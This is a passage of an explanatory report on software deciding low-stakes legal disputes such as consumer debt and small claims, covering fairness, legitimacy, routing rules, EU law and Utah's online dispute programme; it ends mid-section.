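# Automated adjudication of low-stakes disputes: unequal justice and legitimacy

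## What automated adjudication is and why it is disputed

In automated adjudication, software decides a legal dispute or drafts the decision that a person then signs. Courts, government agencies, arbitration bodies and online marketplaces use it or are testing it, mainly for disputes over small sums, such as debts, fines, refunds and benefits. It overlaps with online dispute resolution (ODR), in which a dispute is handled through a website or app, with or without automated decisions. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, trace ODR to the online shopping of the mid-1990s, when buyers and sellers who lived far apart and disagreed over small amounts had no practical way to use a court or mediator. eBay built its own system. Courts later adopted ODR for small claims and traffic cases, and then for evictions and family disputes.

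Lawyers and judges disagree about whether automation helps poor litigants. Critics say it gives people a cheaper and worse kind of justice because they cannot afford better. Defenders answer that these people seldom get a hearing now.

### An ordinary debt case

In a hypothetical case of a very common kind, a woman in Massachusetts stopped paying her credit card some years ago. The bank sold the account to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and collects them for its own profit, and the debt buyer is now suing her for $1,800 in small claims court. Small claims are civil cases below a set money limit, which courts hear under simplified rules and mostly without lawyers. In Ohio, for instance, the limit is $6,000, the defendant need not file a written reply, and the trial should in theory follow within 15 to 40 days, according to *Platform Procedure* (Prescott and Sanchez, 2020),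 a study of the municipal court in Columbus.

Software can be used from the start of a case. The debt buyer's system can generate the claim from its records and file it along with thousands of others. Smaller claimants are beginning to get similar tools. *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026) reported that Garfield AI, a law firm built around software, won a case in which no lawyer oversaw the pre-trial work, and that it cost the client less than $1,000. The court can also use a program to read the filing, enter it on the docket and flag obvious defects, such as a debt too old to sue on.

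Next the woman is sent a letter, which may not reach her. It names a company she has never dealt with. A court chatbot could tell her who is suing her and which form to use. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes such assistants in Florida, New Mexico, Nevada and elsewhere. Suppose she has a partial defence because the bank never recorded a $600 payment. In a small claims court she may be able to turn up and say so. But according to The Journalist's Resource, people sued for debt in many states must first file a formal written answer by a tight deadline, and sometimes pay hundreds of dollars in fees to do it. A guided form could turn her replies to a few questions into that document. A negotiation platform could let her send proof of the payment late in the evening and offer $1,200 in instalments, without taking a day off work.

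If the two sides do not settle and the defendant comes to court, a judge or magistrate hears them both and decides. Software could summarise the papers, draft the ruling or give the ruling itself. If the defendant stays away, the court will normally enter a default judgment, a ruling for the claimant because the other side did not respond or appear. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Effects of Debt Lawsuits on Civil Courts—and Consumers—Obscured by Lack of Data* (2020) describes these as automatic rulings that do not rest on the facts. A program could check the claim before the court enters a default judgment. Ferrari and colleagues report that the Los Angeles Superior Court is developing such a tool with researchers at Stanford.

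After judgment, the debt buyer can try to collect from her wages or bank account. Massachusetts also allows 12% annual interest on judgments, the highest rate in the country according to GBH News (2026). That adds $216 to this debt in the first year. If the judgment is wrong, she needs recourse, meaning a usable way to have it corrected, such as an appeal, review by a court, or a request to reopen the default judgment. Software could prepare that request for her, but a badly designed system could leave her with nobody to send it to.

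### Five degrees of automation

The tools in this story take over very different amounts of the decision.

| Degree | What the software does | Who settles the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Guided forms | Asks plain questions, fills in the court's forms, explains the next step | A judge or other official, as before |
| Online negotiation | Carries offers, messages and documents between the parties | The parties, or a judge if they fail to agree |
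| Decision by fixed rules | Applies rules that people wrote in advance to facts that someone entered as data | In effect, whoever wrote the rules |
| Machine draft signed by a person | Reads the file and proposes a decision | The person who signs, so far as that person really checks |
| Machine decision with no person | Weighs the submissions and issues the decision | The software, unless someone challenges the result |

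Guided forms and online negotiation do not change who decides a dispute, though they may change who takes part. Adjudication is automated only when a system decides the case, using fixed rules or more advanced methods. Most systems called "online courts" go no further than online negotiation. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy observe that courts mostly still avoid letting AI decide, while agencies and private firms already use it for many kinds of decision, with varying amounts of human oversight.

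Fixed rules work where the law leaves little to weigh. Checking whether the time limit for suing has run out usually means comparing dates, and calculating interest is arithmetic. Estonia runs a semi-automated procedure, overseen by clerks, for money claims of up to €7,000, according to an essay by a University of Galway doctoral researcher republished by Stuff (2026). The weakness of rule-based systems is that they can use only the facts someone has entered, so they miss the woman's unrecorded $600 unless the form has a field for it and she fills it in.

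Disputes that arrive as ordinary prose need language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can read submissions and write reasoned decisions. When a person signs what a machine has drafted, much depends on whether that person decided the case before or after seeing the draft. The essay in Stuff gives an example of each. A court in Frankfurt tested a system called Frauke on air passengers' claims, and judges there ruled first and then assembled the written judgment from prepared passages. Taiwan piloted a tool for drink-driving cases and some fraud cases that wrote the whole ruling for a judge to approve or amend, so the judge saw a proposed verdict before deciding.

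Human review, in which a person checks a machine's draft or decision and can change it, is the usual safeguard. Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026), the head of civil justice in England and Wales, doubts in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* that it will work when there are many cases. He described an AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association, a private provider, announced in December 2025 for small construction disputes decided on documents alone. The system evaluates the claims and drafts the award, and a human arbitrator tests the reasoning. But he argued that a judge who receives 1,000 such drafts will come under pressure of time and money to approve them. A signature then no longer distinguishes a machine-assisted decision from a machine-made one, and Vos calls drawing the line between the two the hardest problem in the area.

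Online marketplaces often decide disputes without human involvement, but courts rarely do. According to Vos, eBay handles 60 million disputes a year, 90% of which are resolved without human intervention, though he does not say how many of these the parties settled on the platform and how many software decided for them. The best-known court example is Xiao Zhi 3.0 in Hangzhou, China, which drafts judicial documents and, by some accounts, can decide disputes over e-commerce, product liability and copyright. Evidence on the system is limited. Ferrari and colleagues, who relied on public documents and secondary literature for China, found it unclear how far judicial decisions there depend on AI and whether litigants can refuse its use.

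### Fair procedure and legitimacy

People care about how a decision was made as well as who won. Researchers call the perceived fairness of the process procedural justice. The standard account, by the American psychologist Tom Tyler, has four elements. Voice is the chance to tell one's side before the decision. Neutrality means that the decision-maker applies the same rules to everyone and relies on the facts. Respect means courtesy and regard for a person's rights. Trustworthy motives refers to the belief that the decision-maker is sincerely trying to reach a fair result. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on Tyler's research to argue that people comply because they regard authorities and procedures as proper, and not only because the outcome suits them. Understandable explanations make even the losing party more willing to accept a decision.

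Software meets some of these elements better than others. A program that treats a debt buyer and a debtor by identical rules may look more neutral than a tired magistrate. A text box gives the woman in the example something like voice, but she may well doubt that anything understood what she wrote. Trustworthy motives are the hardest element to meet because software has no motives, so people can only consider those of the court or company that installed it. Researchers measure the net effect as the human–AI fairness gap, which is how much less fair people rate a decision when a machine makes it instead of a person. However, Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy found that preferences depend heavily on context and sometimes favour the machine.

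Perceived fairness contributes to legitimacy, a word with two meanings that writers on this subject often conflate. Perceived legitimacy, the sense Abiri uses, is people's belief that a decision-maker is entitled to be obeyed. Actual legitimacy is the entitlement itself, which depends on law and political principle. A survey that measures people's belief cannot show that a court had the authority to hand its cases to a machine. In UNSW's *AI Insider*, the law professor Lyria Bennett Moses separates the two, arguing that even if AI decisions looked perfect and everybody was persuaded, the process would still conflict with basic rule-of-law values.

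For Vos, actual legitimacy depends on consent and legislation. Commercial parties may agree to a machine arbitrator, but a court that imposed one would have to satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal". He thinks an AI can probably never be one, though he concedes that some disagree. In a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), he accepted that a government might use AI to set the amount of a pension, but called a final judicial decision the citizen's last chance to challenge the result. On that reasoning, an agency can automate more freely than a court because people can challenge the agency's decisions in court.

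### What ordinary courts provide now

Judging an automated system requires knowing what it would replace, which for small debts in the United States is seldom a trial. Pew Charitable Trusts (2024) estimated that 2 million debt collection lawsuits were filed in 2022, and possibly as many as 4.7 million, since court records leave many cases unidentified. One adult in 50 faced such a suit that year, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data* (2022). Filings have grown since. In Massachusetts, claimants filed 146,000 consumer debt cases in 2025, over 60% more than two years earlier, GBH News reported from new court data.

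A few companies bring most of these cases. Nine firms accounted for more than three-quarters of the Massachusetts cases. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that a single debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed 23% of all debt suits in 2025 in the four states with available data. Such a firm is a repeat player, a party that brings many similar cases and so learns which documents a clerk will look at and what a typical defendant will do. The defendant is usually in court for the first time, and fewer than 4% of people sued for debt have a lawyer.

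Most defendants in these cases lose without a hearing. In Massachusetts, 56% of the 2025 cases ended in default judgment, and Pew Charitable Trusts puts the national figure for debt suits at up to 82%. The Debt Collection Lab reports that fewer than 4% of those sued in Oregon file an answer. Rates vary with the court, the kind of case and the year, so none of these numbers is a universal benchmark. Some small debts don't even get the simplified procedure. Debt Collection Lab's *One-Sided Litigation* explains that in California, where collectors come with lawyers, the law generally keeps their low-value claims out of small claims court and on the regular civil docket.

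Lawyers told GBH News that people stay away from court because of fear, work, child care, a notice that never came or a company name they didn't recognise. Prescott and Sanchez add that staying away can be rational. A claimant who would spend $100 going to court over $200 needs a better than even chance of winning to make the trip worthwhile. A defendant with a 30% chance of defeating a $300 claim would save $90 on average by going, and a day's lost wages can easily exceed that. Some defaults are admissions that the money is due, but Prescott and Sanchez think it just as likely that many defaulting parties had a workable defence and found it too expensive to raise. They did not measure this, and Prescott part-owns the company whose negotiation software the study evaluated. Still, more than 40% of small claims in the court they studied ended in default, against about 27% of general civil cases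 in the county's higher court, so simplified procedure had not removed the problem.

A human decision-maker doesn't guarantee much scrutiny either when only one side appears. Alexa Rosenbloom of Harvard Law School told GBH News that "the majority of the time, the decision-maker just sort of rubber stamps it". Some states require debt buyers to file proof of their claims, but Pew Charitable Trusts reports that research from California, Connecticut and Minnesota suggests courts there may not examine that proof thoroughly and may be giving judgment on claims without merit.

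The other part of the baseline is claims that are never brought. Lord Briggs (2026) said his 2016 review of the English civil courts had identified their main weakness as very poor access to justice for people with small to moderate claims, because lawyers cost too much relative to the amount in dispute. A tenant owed a deposit or a customer owed a refund may never sue, and default rates do not include such cases.

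### The charge and the defence

Critics charge that automation will produce stratified justice, in which the quality of process or outcome depends on the parties' wealth. The essay in Stuff predicts that one group of citizens will present their case to a human judge while machines handle everyone else. It also objects that calling a case "simple" is a human decision, often about money that matters a great deal to the person concerned. Markovic (2025), in *Equal Justice and Generative AI*, objects less to the tools than to their introduction into an already unequal system. He expects AI to entrench that inequality unless courts require reasonable checks on factual claims and legal authorities, and unless trained workers help people without lawyers use AI responsibly. It is partly a moral question whether a separate track for small cases would be unjust even if it worked well, but the critics'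 charge also includes three claims that evidence can test.

The accuracy claim is that automated systems reach the wrong result more often in poorer people's cases. Testing this requires an independent judgment of the right result, which is hard to get. Prescott and Sanchez had no reliable measure of accuracy, so they studied changes in default rates, assuming that fewer defaults mean more decisions on the merits. The claim about perceived fairness is that people find the process less fair when a machine decides their case, and may respect the law less as a result. Experiments can measure this difference, but volunteers reading about an imaginary dispute may react differently from debtors facing garnishment. The recourse claim is that poorer parties will find it harder to get a machine's mistakes corrected. Appeal rates are the obvious evidence, but they are easy to misread, since few appeals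 may mean that people were content or that they could not work out how to appeal.

All three claims are about differences between richer and poorer parties, not just averages. A system that makes more errors for everybody is bad but not stratified. A system that improves every group's results could still widen the gap between them if the better-off gained more.

Defenders dispute the comparison. The American Arbitration Association's *How AI Tools Can Close the Justice Gap*, a conversation with two developers of legal software, answers the complaint about second-tier justice by pointing out that most low-income people now get no help. The association has an interest because it offers an AI arbitrator, but the figures on lawyers and defaults give the point considerable support. Vos insists on consent, but he expects many litigants would choose a cheap ruling in minutes over waiting months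 or years for a judge.

The argument for automated adjudication is strongest for people who would otherwise have had no decision on the merits, such as a tenant who would never have sued or a defendant who could not take the day off but would have answered a message on her phone. It is weaker for someone who would have gone to court and talked to a magistrate, because she may lose that hearing. It does not apply to a defendant whose notice went to an old address. She defaults under either system, and an automated one may enter the judgment sooner.

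## Choosing which disputes a machine may decide

Routing rules, which send some disputes to software and the rest to a person, rely on what a court can see when a claim arrives: the amount, the type of claim, the papers and sometimes whether the parties have agreed to anything. The court cannot tell at that point whether the defendant would come to a hearing, stay at home or never receive the letter, so the rules do not always select the people who stand to gain.

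### The rules in use

| Rule | Example | Whom it tends to select |
|---|---|---|
| Money limit | Estonia's payment orders, for claims of up to €8,000 | People whose disputes are small in cash terms |
| Case type | The listed minor offences for which English law allows automatic online convictions | Defendants in whatever kind of case is common and routine |
| Documents only | The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator | Parties who keep records and write well |
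| Consent of both sides | The same AI arbitrator | Parties who respond, and who both expect to benefit |
| Opt-out | Utah's online small claims process, in which people still decide | Everyone who does not ask to leave |
| Contract clause | Arbitration clauses in consumer contracts | Every customer who accepted the terms |

Most systems combine several of these. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) limits its AI arbitrator to construction disputes between two parties who have both opted in. According to *The AI Arbitrator*, an essay on the AAA's website, the cases will therefore tend to be small and straightforward, and the software will never have to judge whether a witness is credible. The parties are also likely to be businesses, which have invoices on file and can ask a lawyer whether to opt in. A consumer debt case may be just as small and as well suited to a decision on documents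 alone, but the parties are a debt buyer and a person without a lawyer.

A documents-only rule avoids having to judge credibility by excluding evidence that depends on it. The woman in the Massachusetts debt case can prove her missing $600 payment if she kept the bank statement. If she paid in cash and lost the receipt, her only evidence is her own account, which a magistrate could question her about but the rule would exclude. The debt buyer's evidence comes from a database in both cases, so the rule would not exclude it.

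The choice between opt-in and opt-out matters most where defendants rarely respond. At the Massachusetts default rate, about 56 of every 100 people sued for debt would stay out of an automated track that required their agreement. If the court automated every case unless someone objected, all 56 would enter the track, most without knowing it. But opt-in does little for these people, because the ordinary court enters judgment against them anyway.

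A company can also get its customers' agreement in advance, in the standard terms of a credit card or phone contract. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, American courts generally enforce clauses that send consumer disputes to a private arbitrator. A clause naming a machine arbitrator would cover customers who never read the terms, and the company would have picked the machine. The AAA essay concedes that it is unsettled whether courts would enforce the resulting awards.

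### Estonia's "robot judge"

The best-known example of a money limit comes from Estonia, but much of what people repeat about it is wrong. In March 2019 Wired reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer to design a "robot judge". According to the summary in Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*, the system would analyse the documents in claims under €7,000 and reach a decision, which the parties could appeal to a human judge. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the Wired article misleading and denied that the public sector had ever had such a project or even an ambition for one. Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When "Your Honor" Is a Robot?*, an attack on AI judges published in The Nation, still states as fact that Estonia uses them for its version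 of small claims court.

The ministry actually planned to automate the order for payment, a simplified procedure for collecting money that the debtor might not contest. One department of one courthouse handled all the applications, which made up around half of Estonia's civil cases. The procedure is now partly automated. *Estonia* (Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, 2026) describes software that generates payment orders from the information the parties supply. It handles claims of up to €8,000, though press accounts still give the limit as €7,000. Creditors can enforce these orders like judgments. Court staff still do some tasks, such as deciding whether the court has jurisdiction and making sure that the papers reach the debtor.

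The ministry was right that Estonia has no robot judge, if that means a machine that weighs two sides' evidence. But software that issues an enforceable order is automated adjudication as this report uses the term, even though it only applies fixed rules. Which claims the procedure settles depends as much on whether the debtor objects as on the amount, since an objection stops the order and the creditor must then pursue the claim in ordinary proceedings. Villu Kõve, the chief justice, said in 2020 that AI might eventually resolve some standard matters from start to finish, with people involved only in disputes or appeals.

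### What $1,000 costs two households

A money limit applies the same figure to everyone, but people differ greatly in how much they can afford to lose. Suppose two households each lose a $1,000 judgment. The incomes and rents below are invented.

| | Poorer household | Well-off household |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income after tax | $2,200 | $10,500 |
| Rent | $1,200 | $2,500 |
| Left after rent | $1,000 | $8,000 |
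| Share of that remainder taken by a $1,000 judgment | 100% | 12.5% |
| Judgment that would take the whole remainder | $1,000 | $8,000 |

The judgment costs the poorer household a full month's income after rent, and the well-off household less than four days' worth. If the poorer household also spends $850 a month on food, transport and bills, it has $150 a month left to put towards the debt and needs about seven months to clear it. Interest at the Massachusetts rate of 12% a year would add roughly $40.

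Suppose a court sends every claim under $6,000, Ohio's small claims limit, to a machine. Both $1,000 cases go to the machine, but an $8,000 dispute, which would hurt the well-off household as much as a $1,000 dispute hurts the poorer one, goes to a human judge. The limit lets software decide disputes worth up to six months of the poorer household's income after rent, but only about three weeks of the well-off household's, so it sorts by wealth even though the court never asks about it. Even the AAA essay, which favours the experiment, notes in passing that small cases are not necessarily small to the parties.

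A debt buyer brings many cases, so one $1,000 judgment hardly matters to it, but the rule that the software applies to all its cases does. The firm therefore has reason to lobby over the software's design, while an individual defendant has reason to care about the result of one case.

There is still a good argument for money limits. In *Lawyers' Monopoly and the Promises of AI*, Bibas (2025), a federal appeals judge, writes that the American system works for disputes worth about $50,000 or more and prices out most of the rest. At $200 an hour, a rate lawyers consider low, five hours of a lawyer's time uses up a $1,000 claim. The amount in dispute is therefore a fair guide to what the parties can sensibly spend on procedure, though it doesn't reliably show how much a mistake would hurt.

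A court could keep the limit but make an exception for hardship, letting a party ask for a human judge if the judgment would cost them more than, say, half a month's income after rent. Requiring proof of income would deter the people the exception is meant for. Ticking a box would be easier for them but would let in some people who do not qualify. The simplest version is to give anyone whose dispute falls below the limit a human judge on request, free of charge, though this helps only people who know to ask.

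### The argument over a second tier

People who warn of two-tier justice mean different things by it. Simshaw (2022) distinguishes three possible outcomes for legal services in *Access to A.I. Justice*. The wealthy might keep superior human lawyers while the poor get inferior machines. AI might instead become better than human lawyers but so expensive that only large firms and their clients have it. Or it might change very little, and people who cannot afford help would go without, as many do now. Simshaw notes that in 2017 only 14% of low-income Americans got adequate help with the legal problems they reported.

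Simshaw's distinction concerns lawyers, but it also applies to judges. People commonly fear that the rich will get a human judge and the poor a machine. Expensive AI could also make justice unequal in a court where every party faced the same machine. A debt buyer could use its records of past cases to learn which wording succeeds, while the defendant wrote her answer with help from a free chatbot. If most debt defendants never logged in to an automated court, it would leave the present division roughly unchanged.

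Simshaw proposes adjusting how much AI is used to suit the person, the legal issue and the process. Under that approach, the sum in dispute could not alone determine whether a machine decides a case. A $1,000 claim for an unpaid invoice between two shops and a $1,000 claim against a tenant with poor English would not automatically be handled the same way.

Lévesque's *Analog Privilege* defines its title term as the unearned ability to avoid an AI system and deal with a human being instead. One example is software that flags possible child mistreatment. It uses records of mental health care paid for by Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Families who pay for a private therapist do not appear in those records, even though no rule exempts them.

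A rule that sends low-stakes disputes to a machine may cover everyone on paper but mainly affect people who cannot afford to avoid it. Existing procedures can be avoided in similar ways. In many courts, a party with a good lawyer can bring a counterclaim large enough to take the case out of the small claims track. A large customer can strike an arbitration clause from a contract before signing it. Someone for whom $1,000 is a minor annoyance can pay the claim instead of contesting it.

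Lévesque does not treat the machine as always the worse option. Automated border lanes began as a perk for elite frequent flyers, who were glad to avoid the queue for a human officer. In this account, power is the ability to choose, whether to leave a harmful system or join a useful one. This fits small disputes well, because a debtor who can get either a quick machine decision at midnight or a magistrate on Tuesday has a choice that neither track alone would give her.

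Mystal objects to the machine itself. Private companies own the systems and keep their workings secret, so a losing party cannot examine the reasoning or challenge it properly on appeal, and the owner can change the system without telling anyone. The software will reproduce the racism in the decisions it was trained on. A machine also computes without deliberating, so it cannot give people the sense that someone has listened to their argument.

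The objection about secrecy is serious for any court that buys a system from a vendor, although a court can publish a set of fixed rules in full. For bias, Mystal relies on a 2016 ProPublica investigation of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. It found that Black defendants were 77% more likely to receive higher risk scores, even after allowing for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender. This evidence is less direct, because COMPAS predicts future behaviour, while a small claims decision is mostly about what happened in the past. The finding is a good reason to audit a debt system, but it cannot show which way that system would err. Mystal also accepts that AI might improve "efficiency, access, speed, cost control", which are most of what its defenders promise.

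One of those defenders is Bibas, whom Mystal quotes as a booster. He begins by noting that American lawyers have called for free representation in civil cases for decades, but courts and legislatures have not provided it. By some surveys, nearly 30% of legal needs go unmet because people "lump it", or do nothing. He argues that most of them would surely prefer reduced procedure to no resolution. People buy food at many prices and see nurses as well as doctors, and he sees no reason why law should come only in an expensive version.

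However, the passage Mystal quotes is about legal assistance. Bibas wants software to help litigants prepare their cases, and judges and court clerks to run simpler hearings in which they ask the questions themselves. He does not propose machine judges, and the difference matters because a litigant can ignore bad advice but not a bad judgment. The comparison with groceries is also weaker for adjudication, since defendants don't choose to be sued the way shoppers choose to buy cheap food.

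Bibas's own evidence complicates the case for machines. He cites a study of a California county whose small claims court handled about 5,000 cases a year in a single courtroom and took an average of 57 days from complaint to trial. At about 20 cases per working day, many probably got only a few minutes, but the court shows that human adjudication can be cheap. He also finds little sign that lawyers make much difference where procedure is informal. A court planning to automate should therefore compare the machine with a well-run small claims court as well as with no hearing.

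The AAA essay extends the argument to judges. It identifies the need for a human judge in every small case as the bottleneck, and suggests that parties who opt in could have an AI judge decide immediately. This would first require proof that such judges get the "right" result, which the essay proposes to gather through arbitration. Volunteers with construction disputes are a sensible group to start with, but success with them would be little evidence that AI judges would get the right result for debtors who have no lawyer and few documents.

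Bibas would keep human lawyers in felony cases and perhaps in divorce and child custody, where clients are distressed and need counsel as well as drafting. If he faced a serious charge or a custody fight himself, he would want the best and most humane lawyer money can buy. That preference is a clear example of Lévesque's analog privilege, although Bibas would keep people in those cases for poor clients too. He chooses cases by the kind of harm at stake, which limits on the amount in dispute ignore. A $1,000 judgment may lead to an eviction if it makes a family miss its rent.

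### When an improvement can still wrong someone

Suppose 100 people are sued for debt. At present, 70 default and 30 see a magistrate. The court then replaces the hearing with an automated process that people can use from a phone, and 60 take part. Thirty more people now get a decision on the merits, which is a large gain. But the 30 who would have seen a magistrate have lost that hearing, and nobody asked whether they were willing to give it up for the others. A report that said only that participation had doubled would leave out this loss.

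If those 30 can still choose the magistrate at no extra cost or delay, their complaint largely disappears. The court may well have the capacity for this, because it was already holding 30 hearings.

The newly included people's complaint is harder to assess. They are better off than before, but they could still object if the court could have given them a human hearing at modest cost and chose not to because people like them rarely protest. A court owes them more than a charity would, since it can order their employer to hand over part of their wages and they cannot take their case elsewhere. Defenders reply that withholding the automated process until everyone can have a judge would leave these 30 people with nothing, for the sake of an equality they would never see. As an argument for opening the automated track, I find no good answer to that.

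 It is a much weaker argument for keeping them there once the court has the money and staff to offer something better.

Real consent would answer many of these objections, but it requires at least that people know what they are agreeing to. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice notes that Estonia tells parties their case is in an expedited procedure, but that the official description does not expressly say the initial decision is produced semi-automatically. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026) reported in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* that judges in California are testing an AI assistant and that litigants will not know whether it is reviewing their case. Although the tool is an assistant and not a judge, litigants cannot refuse its use if they do not know about it.

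People also need a tolerable alternative to the machine. Many litigants may sensibly take a quick ruling over a long wait, as Vos expects, but that would not show that they trust the machine, because they may only be avoiding the queue. Unlike a private arbitrator, who did not create the queue, a court that offers quick rulings controls both the wait and the faster option, and could obtain almost any level of consent by letting the wait grow.

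The timing of consent also matters, because a person who agrees after a dispute has begun knows roughly what is at stake, while a customer accepting standard terms does not. A court can check its own practice by comparing the cost and waiting time for people who decline the machine with those for people who accept it. If poorer parties accept far more often than richer ones in disputes over the same amount, the court should suspect they do so because they cannot afford to wait.

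### Current legal limits

The European Union regulates AI in justice without banning it. Its AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. The same applies to systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", as quoted by Aceris Law. High-risk systems must meet several duties, including human oversight. The Act's preamble adds that AI should support judges and not replace them, but a preamble is not binding in the way an article is.

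The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, give examples of high-risk systems, including software that analyses the facts and submissions and then drafts a judgment. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the category, though a provider can claim an exemption if the system meets one of four conditions.

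These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Their scope is also disputed. According to Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act*, the draft guidelines cover arbitration, and several arbitration institutions raised their treatment as dispute resolution bodies in a joint letter published by the SCC Arbitration Institute (2026). The duties may not apply to simple programs at all, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A payment-order system like Estonia's could be excluded for this reason.

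Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. A legislature can therefore permit automated small claims decisions by statute, with suitable safeguards.

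The word "solely" seems to let a court avoid Article 22 by having someone sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, which held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a draft judgment that officials almost always approve might count as an automated decision, though the case was not about court judgments.

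The Italian Parliament's AI law, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), took effect in October 2025. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, it limits AI in the courts to auxiliary functions and prohibits AI from making judicial decisions. Before the law passed, Maglione reported in *Technology and the future* that the bill reserved every decision on interpreting and applying the law to the magistrate, so small claims are not exempt.

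Some courts have set their own limits on AI. The High Court of Australia's *A Guide to the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) allows justices and staff to summarise documents with AI but not to draft the substantive reasoning of a judgment or replace judicial discretion. As Australia's top court, it hears few small debt cases, so its guide has little direct effect on them. The policy that the High Court of Gujarat, in India, adopted in April 2026 is more relevant because it also covers the district courts, where most cases begin. The text reproduced by TaxGuru forbids using AI to write a judgment, even if a judge reviews it afterwards. Judges may still use AI to improve their wording or suggest an outline, and software may help distribute cases among them using anonymised data such as case type. New York's courts, under a policy described in *A Code of Artificial Conduct*, tell staff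 not to treat AI as a substitute for human judgment and to review everything it produces.

Court policies of this kind bind judges and staff but leave private arbitrators and marketplaces free to automate. They may also be hard for a litigant to enforce. *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (Reason, August 2026) reported a ruling that judicial immunity covers a judge accused of relying wholly on AI in an order. This immunity protects judges from suits for damages over their judicial acts, so a litigant who suspects that a machine decided the case will usually have to appeal.

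## Getting defendants to respond online

When a court sends a claim to an online process, the claimant can usually win by default if the defendant never logs in, however good the process is. Researchers or journalists have measured ODR programmes for small claims run by courts in Utah, Ohio and Texas. In all three, software carries messages between the parties, and a judge decides if they cannot agree. A court that automated the judge's decision would still have to get the same defendants to log in.

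### From the summons to the first message

Utah launched its programme in September 2018 in West Valley City, near Salt Lake City. The claimant files a sworn statement of the claim and then has 120 days to arrange service, the formal delivery of the court papers, including a summons (the court's notice of the lawsuit), to the defendant. Under the Utah Supreme Court's *Standing Order No. 13* (2018), the defendant must register on the court's website within 14 days of service or ask the court to excuse her. If she does neither, the claimant can ask for a default judgment for up to the full amount claimed.

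A defendant who registers joins an online chat with the claimant and a facilitator, a neutral person who can help them settle but cannot decide the case. The facilitator normally allows up to 14 days for the chat, and if the two sides don't settle, the court sets a trial 7 to 21 days later. The chat matters most to defendants who owe the money. According to Utah Courts' *Small Claims*, the official guide for litigants, a lender can agree to a payment plan, but a judge at trial cannot give a defendant one.

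Utah's ordinary procedure requires less of a defendant. Under Utah Courts' *Rules of Small Claims Procedure*, the clerk sets a trial date as soon as the claimant files. The defendant doesn't have to send an answer, because the court treats every allegation as denied. She defaults only if she misses the trial. On the online track, she can also lose by failing to respond within two weeks of service, before the court has set a trial date.

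| Step | How a court loses the defendant |
|---|---|
| Service | The papers go to an old address, or someone else in the household takes them |
| Reading the summons | She looks for a hearing date, finds none and misses the instruction to register |
| Reaching the website | She mistypes a long address, or has no internet access |
| Finding her case | The name, case number or court she enters does not match the record |
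| Meeting the deadline | She opens the papers late, or puts off a task she does not understand |

Small losses at each step add up. If one in ten of the remaining defendants dropped out at each of the five steps, only about 59 of every 100 would complete them all.

The Markup's *Payday Lenders Are Big Winners in Utah’s Chatroom Justice Program* (2022) describes how one borrower, Samantha Thompson, never registered to respond to her case online. She had taken a high-interest loan from Action Rent to Own and fell behind when her husband lost his job. A private investigator served her at home, and she read the papers but saw no date or place for a hearing. The instruction to register was in the middle of the third page of a five-page packet, followed by a case-sensitive web address of 55 characters. The next page had a different address of 31 characters. Thompson did not know that the online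 system existed. Four weeks later she learned that the court had entered judgment against her for $671.42 plus $324 in costs, which the lender would collect from her wages.

The lender had a much easier start. Utah Courts' *Notice to Plaintiff of Online Dispute Resolution* (2018) promised claimants an email with instructions for registering, while defendants had to work from paper. Action Rent to Own had also filed 363 cases through the system in that court before it sued Thompson, who was using the process for the first time.

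By then, Utah's court administrators had asked for a test of the system. For *The Utah Online Dispute Resolution Platform* (2020), Butler, Mauet and colleagues recruited low-income people in Arizona whose characteristics matched national data on people with personal loans from non-bank lenders. They watched participants try to use the existing summons and website, ran three design workshops, and then tested a redesigned version. The two rounds of testing involved 16 of the project's 34 participants. Participants had serious difficulty at several points between the summons and a settlement. The researchers mainly recommended making the move from paper to website easier, along with simplifying registration and giving users clearer information about their legal options.

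A test with sixteen people is enough to find a confusing page, but it cannot show what share of real defendants that page stops. The test also probably understates the problem, because its participants had agreed to try, while a real debtor may not even open their post.

### Utah's conflicting figures

A 2016 planning paper for Utah's programme, *ODR Conceptual Design II*, listed fewer default judgments among the programme's goals, along with a system that people who file once could use as effectively as those who file constantly.

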